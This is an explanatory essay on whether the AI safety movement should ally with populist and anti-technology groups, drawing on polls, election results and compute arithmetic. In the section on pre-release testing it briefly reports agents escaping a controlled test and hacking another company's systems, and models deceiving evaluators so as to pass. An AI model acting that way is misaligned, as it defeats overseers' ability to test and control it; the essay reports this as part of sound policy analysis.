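# Whether the AI safety movement should ally with populist or anti-technology groups to pass safety regulation

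## Who would be allying with whom, and what counts as an alliance?

The AI safety movement is the network of researchers, organisations, funders and activists whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The most extreme form of this risk is called existential risk, or x-risk. The movement is small, but far more people dislike AI because of concerns about jobs, children, electricity bills or billionaires. Since 2025 the movement has been arguing about whether to ally with these people to get safety laws passed.

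Some of these potential partners are populists, on the left or the right, who see politics as a conflict between ordinary people and a self-serving elite, in this case the owners and executives of AI companies. Others belong to anti-technology groups, which oppose AI or its infrastructure as such and have no interest in a safer version. Most of the evidence about alliances with either comes from the United States, where states write their own AI laws, donors can spend without limit on elections, and some towns vote directly on data centres. It is uncertain how well this evidence applies to other political systems.

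### The movement and its inside game

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the movement back to the Extropians, a mailing list from about 1995 whose members wanted to speed up technological change. One member was a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Around 1998 he called reaching the "Singularity", the moment when machine intelligence takes off, "the Interim Meaning of Life". A few years later he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI. He never found a satisfactory answer, and he now wants AI development stopped. His blog gave rise to the online forum LessWrong, whose users took human-level AI seriously well before the wider public did.

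The money came from effective altruism, which is both a philosophy (use evidence and reason to do the most good) and the network of people who try to live by it. Effective altruists first focused on global poverty, but as they came to give more weight to future generations, they gave higher priority to preventing extinction. By 2019, leading figures among them ranked rogue AI as the century's most pressing existential threat. Their most influential institution is the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Justen, whose employer it funds, it has directed more than $530 million to work on AI risk since 2016.

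The movement is also close to the companies it worries about, especially Anthropic. Seven senior employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety. Moskovitz was a major early investor. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to one of Anthropic's founders and joined the company in January 2025. The head of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Justen describes a movement split over Anthropic, which some see as the cautious company that might save the day and others see as a hypocrite. Populists who think the owners of AI are the problem will notice these ties too.

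For most of its history the movement has preferred what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes as an "inside game". Advocates seek influence by taking research jobs at AI companies, government posts and think tank positions, rather than through public pressure. They did this partly because they feared not being taken seriously, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Temperament probably mattered too. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Leicht gives a more substantial reason in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*: the technology keeps changing, and the useful policies change with it. A small group of specialists can drop last year's demand and take up a new one, which a mass movement mostly can't do.

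The inside game of persuading policymakers directly did win some safety measures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required transparency from AI developers, the British government set up an institute that hired top staff from the companies to test their models, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included testing and disclosure rules that safety advocates had championed. Then President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU began weakening and delaying its Act. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates), with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Transformer reports that some advocates have since turned to movement-building, which means organising many ordinary people into a lasting constituency that can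 reward or punish politicians.

### The possible partners

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide that the Higher Ground Institute updated just after the November 2026 midterms, sorts the people fighting over AI in American politics into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. AI Safety is roughly the electoral form of the movement described above. It wants binding rules for the leading companies now and wants both parties to take up the issue.

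The Tech Right is the opponent. Its best-known figures, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. Pragmatists shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns, so they are useful contacts but not a source of mass support. That leaves three factions as possible allies.

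Of the potential allies, the AI Ethics movement has dealt with the AI safety movement the longest and is in some ways the most hostile to it. Its members, most prominently the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, care about harms that AI is already doing, such as biased hiring tools and facial recognition, surveillance, and the exploitation of workers. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) explains that some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) says the reaction among people working on AI policy revealed an emerging, identity-based conflict between those worried about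 present harms and those worried about future ones.

AI Populists are newer and sit mostly on the left. Gage, in *The AI Factions*, the September edition of the same guide, says they begin by asking who has power, while every other faction begins by asking what AI is. On this analysis, most people are open to the technology but not to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with it. AI Populists sincerely object to surveillance, deepfakes and job losses, and also use these issues to recruit people to larger demands about wealth and power. Their groups draw support from teachers' unions, Democratic donors and some employees of AI companies.

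MAGA Populists are the part of President Trump's base that distrusts the technology companies he has befriended. Their loudest spokesman is Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley and former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene also speak for them. They have practical worries about jobs and children, and spiritual ones as well. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* quotes Hawley calling Americanism incompatible with "the transhumanist revolution", by which he means a supposed wish among the technology elite to use AI to remake human beings. These populists could bring voters and airtime to an alliance, but not much access. Axios's *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that when the group Humans First claimed to represent the MAGA base, sources familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

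Local opponents of data centres come from across these factions. Gage cites a mid-2026 survey of 1,320 people in which 61% of voters opposed a data centre near their home and 14% supported one. That November, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. These opponents tend to be neighbours with complaints about power bills or water, and they may have no view on AI. Construction unions often support data centres because they want the building jobs.

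Two activist groups remain, and outsiders easily confuse them. PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of more powerful general-purpose AI, ultimately by treaty. According to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI has operated since 2023 on about $600,000 in total. It has groups in more than 15 countries, and its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders and approach. Stop AI is more radical. It wants a permanent ban, and its members barricade the entrances of company offices.

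Very few of these people oppose the technology itself. Stop AI, which comes closest, demands in its written proposal that governments destroy every existing model at least as capable as GPT-4 and ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video entirely. It also proposes eventually limiting training to 10¹² computing operations, which is a ten-trillionth of the 10²⁵ at which its ban would begin and low enough to cover most neural networks in ordinary use. Even so, Stop AI answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether it wants to ban all AI. Most PauseAI members, by contrast, consider themselves techno-optimists, according to the group's *FAQ*, and its plan would leave almost all existing AI legal.

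AI Populists object to AI's owners, more or less by definition. AI Ethics is harder to classify because it began with complaints about how companies build and use AI, but Justen sees it merging into a wider left-leaning camp that despises AI products more than people who think AI may end the world do. The populist right objects to both the owners and the technology. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls the right's AI sceptics "not necessarily full Luddites". Bannon told Blaze Media, for *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), that "we are summoning the demon", which sounds like a complaint about the technology itself, but in the same interview he said the issue was whether "the tech bros" or the American people are in charge.

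### Three different halts

American arguments about AI involve three proposals to stop something, and people use the words "moratorium" and "pause" loosely enough to mix them up.

Federal preemption means a national rule that prevents states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. It matters a great deal for AI because many states have begun to pass AI laws in the absence of a federal framework. The bluntest version was the state-law moratorium, a 2025 proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. It failed in Congress, as did a second attempt at preemption through the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Preemption can also be part of a trade. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would turn the most ambitious state rules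 on advanced AI into federal law and in exchange preempt many other state laws, as the industry wants. A safety advocate can therefore oppose the state-law moratorium and still consider accepting preemption in return for strong enough federal safety rules.

A data centre moratorium is a halt to building or approving the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. A town, a county or a whole country could adopt one, and it would not affect computers already running. AI Populists treat a moratorium as their main tool, on the theory that slowing construction allows time for broader rules, although some of them think it is the wrong thing to campaign for.

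A pause would stop developers from working on more capable AI systems, wherever their computers are. PauseAI (2024) proposed to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It wanted the pause to be global so that no country loses by going first. Enforcing this requires some measure of "more powerful", and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* suggested the total computation used in a training run.

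### Degrees of alliance

Groups can work together loosely or closely, and working closely has drawbacks. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the social movement researcher Charles Tilly the idea that politicians notice a movement for its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Two groups that work closely together show more unity and commitment than two that happen to agree, but each then finds it harder to disown what the other says or does. Leicht points to research on the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderates, and reads it as showing that moderates can benefit so long as the public sees them as clearly distinct from the radicals. The more closely moderates work with radicals, the harder it is for the public to see them as distinct.

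In the loosest form of alliance, groups work separately toward the same result in a vote. In July 2025 Bannon, Greene, Hawley and the Republican senator Rand Paul opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left, and the Senate voted 99–1 to strip it from a budget bill. None of them had to take responsibility for the others. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but its contribution was very small compared with Bannon's. Leicht thinks this is the only reason the moratorium's supporters could not dismiss the public anger as the work of safety groups. The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody can promise a legislator that the same people will support the next effort.

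Groups that sign a common letter put their agreement in writing. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered hundreds of public figures, among them Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, behind a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Such a list is meant to show broad support, but it also lets a journalist ask any signatory about any other. The letter commits its signatories to very few words, which helps because, as Gage notes, "safety" means extinction risk to one faction, bias and discrimination to another and the protection of children to a third.

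Partners who share a platform reach each other's audiences, but neither controls what the other says. For example, Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, where Sanders wanted a treaty with China and Bannon wanted to cut China off.

Funding a partner goes further, because the money lets the partner do things it otherwise could not. Guardrails Alliance, an AI Populist super PAC that campaigns against candidates, had raised $742,000 by September 2026, including $200,000 from a single OpenAI employee. It is unclear whether concern about catastrophic risk motivated that donor, but the gift shows how such funding works and how easily outsiders can see it, since US election law makes such donations public. A donor has some say over the partner's plans and shares the blame for its mistakes. Funding can also lead to accusations of astroturfing, which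 means passing off support that funders have organised and paid for as spontaneous. Leicht expects much more money of this kind as AI companies go public and their staff become rich, and he warns that it will mobilise opponents if it flows too narrowly and visibly.

The closest form of alliance is a single organisation with one programme. PauseAI US, for example, welcomes people worried about AI for any reason, provided they accept its proposed solutions. Such an organisation can present a single position to politicians and tell them how many voters support it. But it has no separate partner to disown, and if enough of its members care more about something else, they can change the programme from within. Critics call this movement capture. PauseAI, a separate organisation, has chosen a narrower base. Da Rui and Fournes want it to focus on catastrophic risk, are wary of the wider anti-AI scene,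 and rule out alliances with anyone they expect to foster violence or use tactics that undermine their longer-term aims.

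## How far do the demands of populist groups reduce catastrophic risk?

An alliance with people who dislike AI helps the AI safety movement only if the laws those people want would lower catastrophic risk, or if they would also support laws that do. Large majorities of Americans say they worry about AI threatening human survival when pollsters ask about that alone, but it comes at or near the bottom when pollsters offer a list of dangers. The demands that draw crowds are mostly about the other dangers, and several would do little to stop a company from building a dangerous system.

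### What the public fears

Fear of extinction was common well before the current backlash. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), and 72% of voters preferred to slow its development. Concern looks similar in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, in which 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, and both are easy to say yes to because they ask only about what AI "could eventually" or "could potentially" do.

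However, existential risk ranks low among the public's concerns. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to engage with AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Existential risk came last among their concerns in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 found a similar order. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% of Americans saw a "high risk" of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it. Human extinction came last, though a third of Americans (33%) still saw a high risk of it.

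Some of the higher-ranked fears overlap with catastrophic risk. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a US study of 16 concerns by Travis M., authoritarian control ranked in the top three, along with misinformation and scams. When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Human misuse could kill very large numbers of people, for instance through an engineered pandemic, but respondents probably didn't have this in mind. The Seismic respondents, from the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*.

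The polls on what governments should do are closer to the safety movement's own position. Gallup found in October 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if capabilities developed more slowly. A year later, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Slower development was the only drawback mentioned in either question. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September 2026, asked about safety and international competition together. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad one.

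In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. So the safety movement's central aim is popular, but people do not clearly prefer it to other aims. General dislike of AI is also strong. In a 2026 NBC News poll cited by Transformer, voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

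Concern of this kind has not turned into a large movement against extinction risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) note in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not mobilised people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. Two of them work for Seismic, which has a stake in a different kind of message, but protests about extinction risk have been small, which fits their account.

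Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the group Humans First, told Transformer that the big protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these "symptoms". In his view, the underlying problem is unaccountable billionaires with no guardrails, who also obstruct people worried about extinction. Even if he is right, addressing any one of these issues would not necessarily reduce catastrophic risk.

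In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic, names three things that make advanced AI safer: better methods for building a given level of capability safely, better ability to measure and forecast the danger, and the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Populist groups' demands can be checked against this list. A law that improves none of the three can still be a good law, but it can affect catastrophic risk only indirectly.

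### Data centre moratoria

A data centre moratorium is an attempt to slow AI development, whether or not its supporters see it that way. Companies build data centres largely because training with more computing power is one of the main ways to make models more capable. But in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* argued that limits on data centres may be insufficient. If some states block construction, companies will build in others, and if the whole country does, they will build abroad. Engineers can also improve the algorithms, which makes models more capable without more computing power. And AI may become dangerous before a shortage of data centres slows its development. The Center concluded that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on the development process itself.

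Researchers combine hardware and algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute, the computing power a developer would have needed to get the same result with older methods. If the computing power used to train the largest models grows fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, compared with fivefold without better algorithms. These round numbers are close to 2024 estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute. It found that training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year, and that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly 3 times a year.

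If every government on earth froze computing power completely, the factor of 5 would become 1, and effective compute would triple each year. Developers have tended to get a similar-sized improvement each time they multiply compute by a given factor, so the two growth rates should be compared using logarithms. Since log 3 / log 15 is about 0.41, progress would continue at about 41% of its former pace, rather than a fifth. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

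| Scenario | Growth of effective compute per year | Share of former rate | Time to make what was a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze (compute 5×, efficiency 3×) | 15× | 100% | 1 year |
| Worldwide freeze, efficiency still 3× | 3× | 41% | 2.5 years |
| Worldwide freeze, efficiency falls to 2× | 2× | 26% | 3.9 years |
| Worldwide freeze, if efficiency was growing 6× all along | 6× (formerly 30×) | 53% | 1.9 years |
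| A fifth of the world's new compute blocked for a year, none of it moved | 12.6× | 94% | 1.07 years |

Efficiency growth could plausibly fall because algorithmic research needs computers too. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and they often have to test an idea in a large model even after it works in a small one. With a fixed supply of computers, they can run only so many large experiments. How much this would slow them is uncertain, and the figure of 2 is only an illustration. But companies could also shift computers from serving customers to training, so training compute might keep growing for some time after the total supply stopped growing. AI systems are also doing more of the research, which may raise efficiency growth above 3. The 6× row is a guess at what that would mean.

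No government has proposed a worldwide freeze, and the actual measures are local or, at most, national. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more in August 2026, and then paused environmental permits. The economist Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, says the Texas pause put almost 20% of planned American capacity at risk of delay. He opposes moratoria, so he has reason to make the number sound large. But even if the pause held up a fifth of new computing power worldwide and none of the projects moved, a year-long pause would cut growth in compute from 5 times to 4.2, slow progress to 94% of its former rate, and delay AI by less than a month.

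The real effect is probably far smaller. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a state which bans data centres for a year delays AI by about 5 to 10 hours, again on the assumption that no blocked project moves. His estimate is reported by the blogger Andy Masley, an effective altruist who worries about AI risk and has spent more than a year rebutting claims about data centres' environmental harm. Masley adds that projects do move, because training centres need little besides power and empty land, and a county that turns one away usually has competitors. His impression is that the big companies mostly go elsewhere rather than fight local opposition. Some are going as far as Malaysia, where Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

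How much a ban reduces risk also depends on which computers it affects. Masley thinks frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no successful local campaign against any of them. If he is right, most restrictions make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users without stopping the training runs he fears. He considers this a bad trade for safety, since the models keep improving while the public has less experience with what they can do.

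A national ban would have a much larger effect. By Lacalle's figures, the United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, so a ban there would at first cover most of the global build-out. Whether the effect lasted would depend on how many of the chips could go elsewhere. Masley thinks that slowing AI much would take a national moratorium combined with strong export controls, and the AI researcher David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that anyone who wants to stop AI needs to target the chips. Lacalle argues instead that a moratorium would let Chinese companies catch up, because China lacks advanced chips while America lacks electricity and political consent, and a moratorium would add an American bottleneck to a race in which China already has one.

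Even a national ban on new data centres might take effect too late. Lacalle says a 100-megawatt data centre takes around 24 months to build in the United States, so a government that only stopped approving new ones would have little effect on the supply of computers for about two years. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a report on how fast AI research is accelerating, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Zvi reports in *AI #194* that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline forecast now puts an intelligence explosion in 2027, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Zvi thinks people have revised their forecasts too much and advises them to prepare for a fairly normal 2029 as well. In that slower scenario, a halt to approvals would have time to limit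 the supply of computers.

One reply in favour of data centre limits comes from Grace (2026), who argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the movement worries far too much about getting regulation exactly right. She thinks clumsy regulation usually slows AI by accident, and that slowing AI is the goal. This answers the objection that moratoria are crude, but a ban that delays the industry by ten hours is still ineffective.

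Some evidence suggests that the obstruction costs the industry more than that. Lacalle says local opposition blocked or delayed around $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, in a year when AI investment will total $690–725 billion. According to Newcomer's *The Blue Tsunami Is a Victory for Democracy*, AI infrastructure and chip stocks fell sharply two days after the midterms on fears of a slower build-out. But a delayed project may still go ahead, and investors can lose money on data centres without AI research slowing.

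The best reply is that few national campaigners want a moratorium by itself. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* calls for one together with a ban on superintelligence. A moratorium that lasts until Congress passes AI laws also works as leverage, because the industry can resume building data centres only by accepting the laws. That leverage could matter more than any direct effect on computing power. Masley fears that a moratorium would instead make further regulation harder. A politician who has backed one can claim to have done something about AI, and rules for frontier models then seem like an unnecessary second bill. Both outcomes are plausible, and the arithmetic can't show which is more likely.

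### Children, workers and lawsuits

Child protection has the weakest direct connection to catastrophic risk. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, is a fair example. According to Zvi's *AI #138 Part 2*, the law requires chatbot operators to have procedures for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users to crisis hotlines, and tell minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. A company can comply and still train more powerful models as before. The rules cover conversations with customers, but a loss of control could begin inside a company before it releases the model.

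Populist demands do more to reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. A child-safety law can establish that a state may impose duties on AI companies, and give regulators some practice in enforcing them. But it can also be an easy concession for the industry. Newsom vetoed a stronger child-safety bill, AB 1064, after industry lobbying, and signed a weaker one. OpenAI organised its own child-safety coalition, and some of the child-safety groups it claimed as partners did not know the company was involved, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*.

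Limits on replacing workers could reduce risk in two ways. They would reduce what companies can earn from automation, and therefore what they can spend on the next model, though nobody knows by how much. They would also slow what safety researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of society without a sudden takeover, as AI systems do more of the work and make more of the decisions. Keeping people in their jobs is nearly a direct remedy for this risk. It does much less to prevent a single system from escaping control, which could happen even if people kept their jobs.

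A limit on replacing workers with AI would matter greatly for safety if it covered AI researchers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* says AI companies aim to remove people from AI development altogether, so that models build the next generation of models by themselves. The Center fears that progress would then become too fast for humans to follow. But truck drivers and junior office workers have little reason to campaign for a rule that protects AI researchers' jobs.

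Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful in advance. This works best for harms that are large enough to hurt the company but small enough for it to pay for, such as a hacking incident or a fatal software failure. Extinction is outside this range because nobody would be left to sue, and damages from smaller catastrophes could still exceed what the company is worth. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At $10 million per death, that would cover 150,000 deaths, and the threat of damages beyond that amount would add no further deterrent.

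A court order to stop can avoid this problem because it comes before the harm. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking to prevent what they call the companies' "unlawful path to disaster". They make a catastrophic-risk argument, saying that the companies neither understand their systems nor know how to control them, and they quote the companies' leaders on the danger. The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, so the suit is an example of safety advocates working with people who have other concerns. It is unclear whether a court will order a company to stop over a harm that has not yet happened.

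### Testing before release and a ban on superintelligence

Testing before release is the popular demand closest to what the safety movement has long asked for. It makes danger easier to measure, and it also holds back development if the tester can refuse permission. Such testing is voluntary in the United States. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) explains that President Trump chose a partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models, instead of a mandate for the whole industry. The Sanders moratorium bill does include a mandate, making federal review of AI products before their release a condition for lifting the moratorium. Dossier's *Safe and Effective*, a hostile account, complains that the bill doesn't name the agency or define "safe and effective", and that any administration could use such vague powers to censor AI. The missing definition is also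 a problem for safety, because a test without a defined standard may pass a dangerous model.

Even a well-drafted law would leave two gaps. First, testing before release may be too late. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and a rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would not have prevented this. A law could fix that by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally, or during training. The second gap is harder to close. TVW mentions reports of models trying to deceive their evaluators in controlled simulations, and a model that behaves well only when tested can pass. How much testing reduces risk therefore depends on how good the tests are, and improving them takes research, which a coalition can't replace by turning out voters.

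A ban on superintelligence directly addresses catastrophic risk. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found, told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods and understanding would go "catastrophically wrong". If he is right, an effective ban would remove most of the danger, far more than any other populist demand would. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger. In his view, a ban would prevent little harm, and it might concentrate power further if it left the strongest systems in a few hands.

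Even people who accept Scher's premise disagree about who should stop. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause, but objects to telling cautious companies and countries to stop even if others continue. If the attempt at a global pause fails, he argues, the world will need careful developers in the lead, and a unilateral stop will have removed them. Zvi replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. The disagreement matters for any alliance with American populists, because a campaign in one country can win a national law much more easily than a treaty. A national ban would still stop the American companies, which have most of the computers, but its value after that would depend on what China did and how soon.

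More people want to slow AI development than to stop it completely. In a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans wanted to slow AI development and few wanted to end it. When Quinnipiac offered several options for American AI companies, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. A ban on superintelligence falls between the two, since it would leave today's chatbots alone. Voters' support for it may depend on whether they understand it as a ban on AI or as a limit on how powerful AI can get.

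## Why do supporters say safety laws need a mass coalition?

Supporters of a mass coalition usually admit that a campaign against data centres is not a campaign against extinction. Their claim is about power. They think strong safety laws will not pass, or will not last, until many more people fight for them than now worry about AI killing everyone. The case has four premises:

1. Experts and insiders have won safety measures, but those measures were weak or did not last.
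2. AI companies can outspend experts, but they can't outvote the public.
3. Congress will write AI laws for whichever organised groups turn up.
4. People who start out worried about jobs or unaccountable power can come to worry about losing control of AI.

If these are true, a movement of specialists will get little on its own and could get more as part of something larger.

### The record of the inside game

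The usual examples of gains that did not last are Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded, and the EU's AI Act, which the EU has delayed. The other main example is California's bill SB 1047, which never became law.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered only very large models, broadly those that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year, keep the ability to shut a model down, protect whistleblowers, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths. Safety advocates considered the bill moderate. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Fortune (2026), he worried that it would stifle innovation and was too broad.

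Scott Alexander describes the fight over the bill from the supporters' side on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned most loudly against the bill, but it was one of several major opponents, and another may have had more political influence. When opponents released a poll with loaded wording, supporters responded by agreeing on fair wording with people from the other side. Alexander counts the average Californian as the bill's most important supporter, but these Californians were not organised, and Newsom probably had little reason to think they would remember the bill when they next voted.

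Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, drew a similar lesson in a 2025 report. Transformer quotes its conclusion that most AI safety advocacy has been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The group argued that social movements could press companies and policymakers to be as cautious as the public wants. It thought movements might suit AI particularly well because the technology changes quickly and unpredictably and affects so many parts of life. Leicht disagrees because he thinks a mass movement can't change its demands fast enough to keep up with the technology. They may both be right, since a movement can respond quickly to a scandal but take years to drop an outdated demand.

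The best reply to this premise is that insider lobbying later succeeded. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. Neither law had a mass movement behind it. In an interview with Qureshi, a representative of Encode, an advocacy group that worked on both, credits the leadership of three determined state legislators. However, the representative concedes that many companies were already writing the safety plans that the laws require, and says the real gain is that governments are learning how to regulate AI. The New York bill was also narrowed before the governor signed it. In December 2025 Transformer ran one headline that Governor Kathy Hochul "guts the RAISE Act" and another that she was trying to turn it into an SB 53. So a small team can pass a law that the industry accepts, but there is much less evidence that it can pass one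 that the industry opposes throughout.

A mass coalition also may not have prevented the losses. Any president can rescind a predecessor's executive order, so public support would have protected Biden's only by persuading Congress to put it into law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though it had some allies from outside the safety movement, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A union's endorsement is much less than a mass coalition, but the veto suggests that endorsements alone are not enough.

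### Money and votes

Alex McCoy, who later helped found Irreplaceable, the successor to Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety "as a persuasive cause" will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with constituencies that can lend it their power. Some Republicans agree. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party and now works on AI risk, told Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that even trillions of dollars from big tech probably wouldn't move public opinion much, because Americans don't trust the companies.

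The November 2026 midterms were the first general election to test this premise, and the spending figures count against half of it. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million coming from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. The industry's side was outspent, although an AI company also funded its opponents. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the main safety PACs. McHugh writes in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that some safety advocates commonly describe themselves as "not capital constrained". A movement with that much money can pay for its own advertisements and lobbyists, so it depends less on allies than McCoy suggests.

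This advantage may not last. Leading the Future, the main industry network, finished with more than $20 million unspent, enough to have put the Tech Right's spending ahead. Spending by one side can also provoke the other. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, argued in Fortune that investors created Leading the Future in direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation.

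The election results gave more support to the other half of the premise, that the industry can't outvote the public. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. The two populist PACs that campaigned against candidates claim eleven wins out of eleven, but both count the defeat of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the wins cover ten candidates. Gage warns that many of the ten might have lost anyway, because most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. One of the ten, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so a wave against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to show that AI was the cause.

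The local votes on data centres are better evidence, because people voted directly on the industry's projects and the industry lost 40 of 41 votes. However, laws on advanced AI rarely go to a popular vote. Legislatures pass them and a governor or president signs them, and a company whose candidate lost the election can still lobby the winner.

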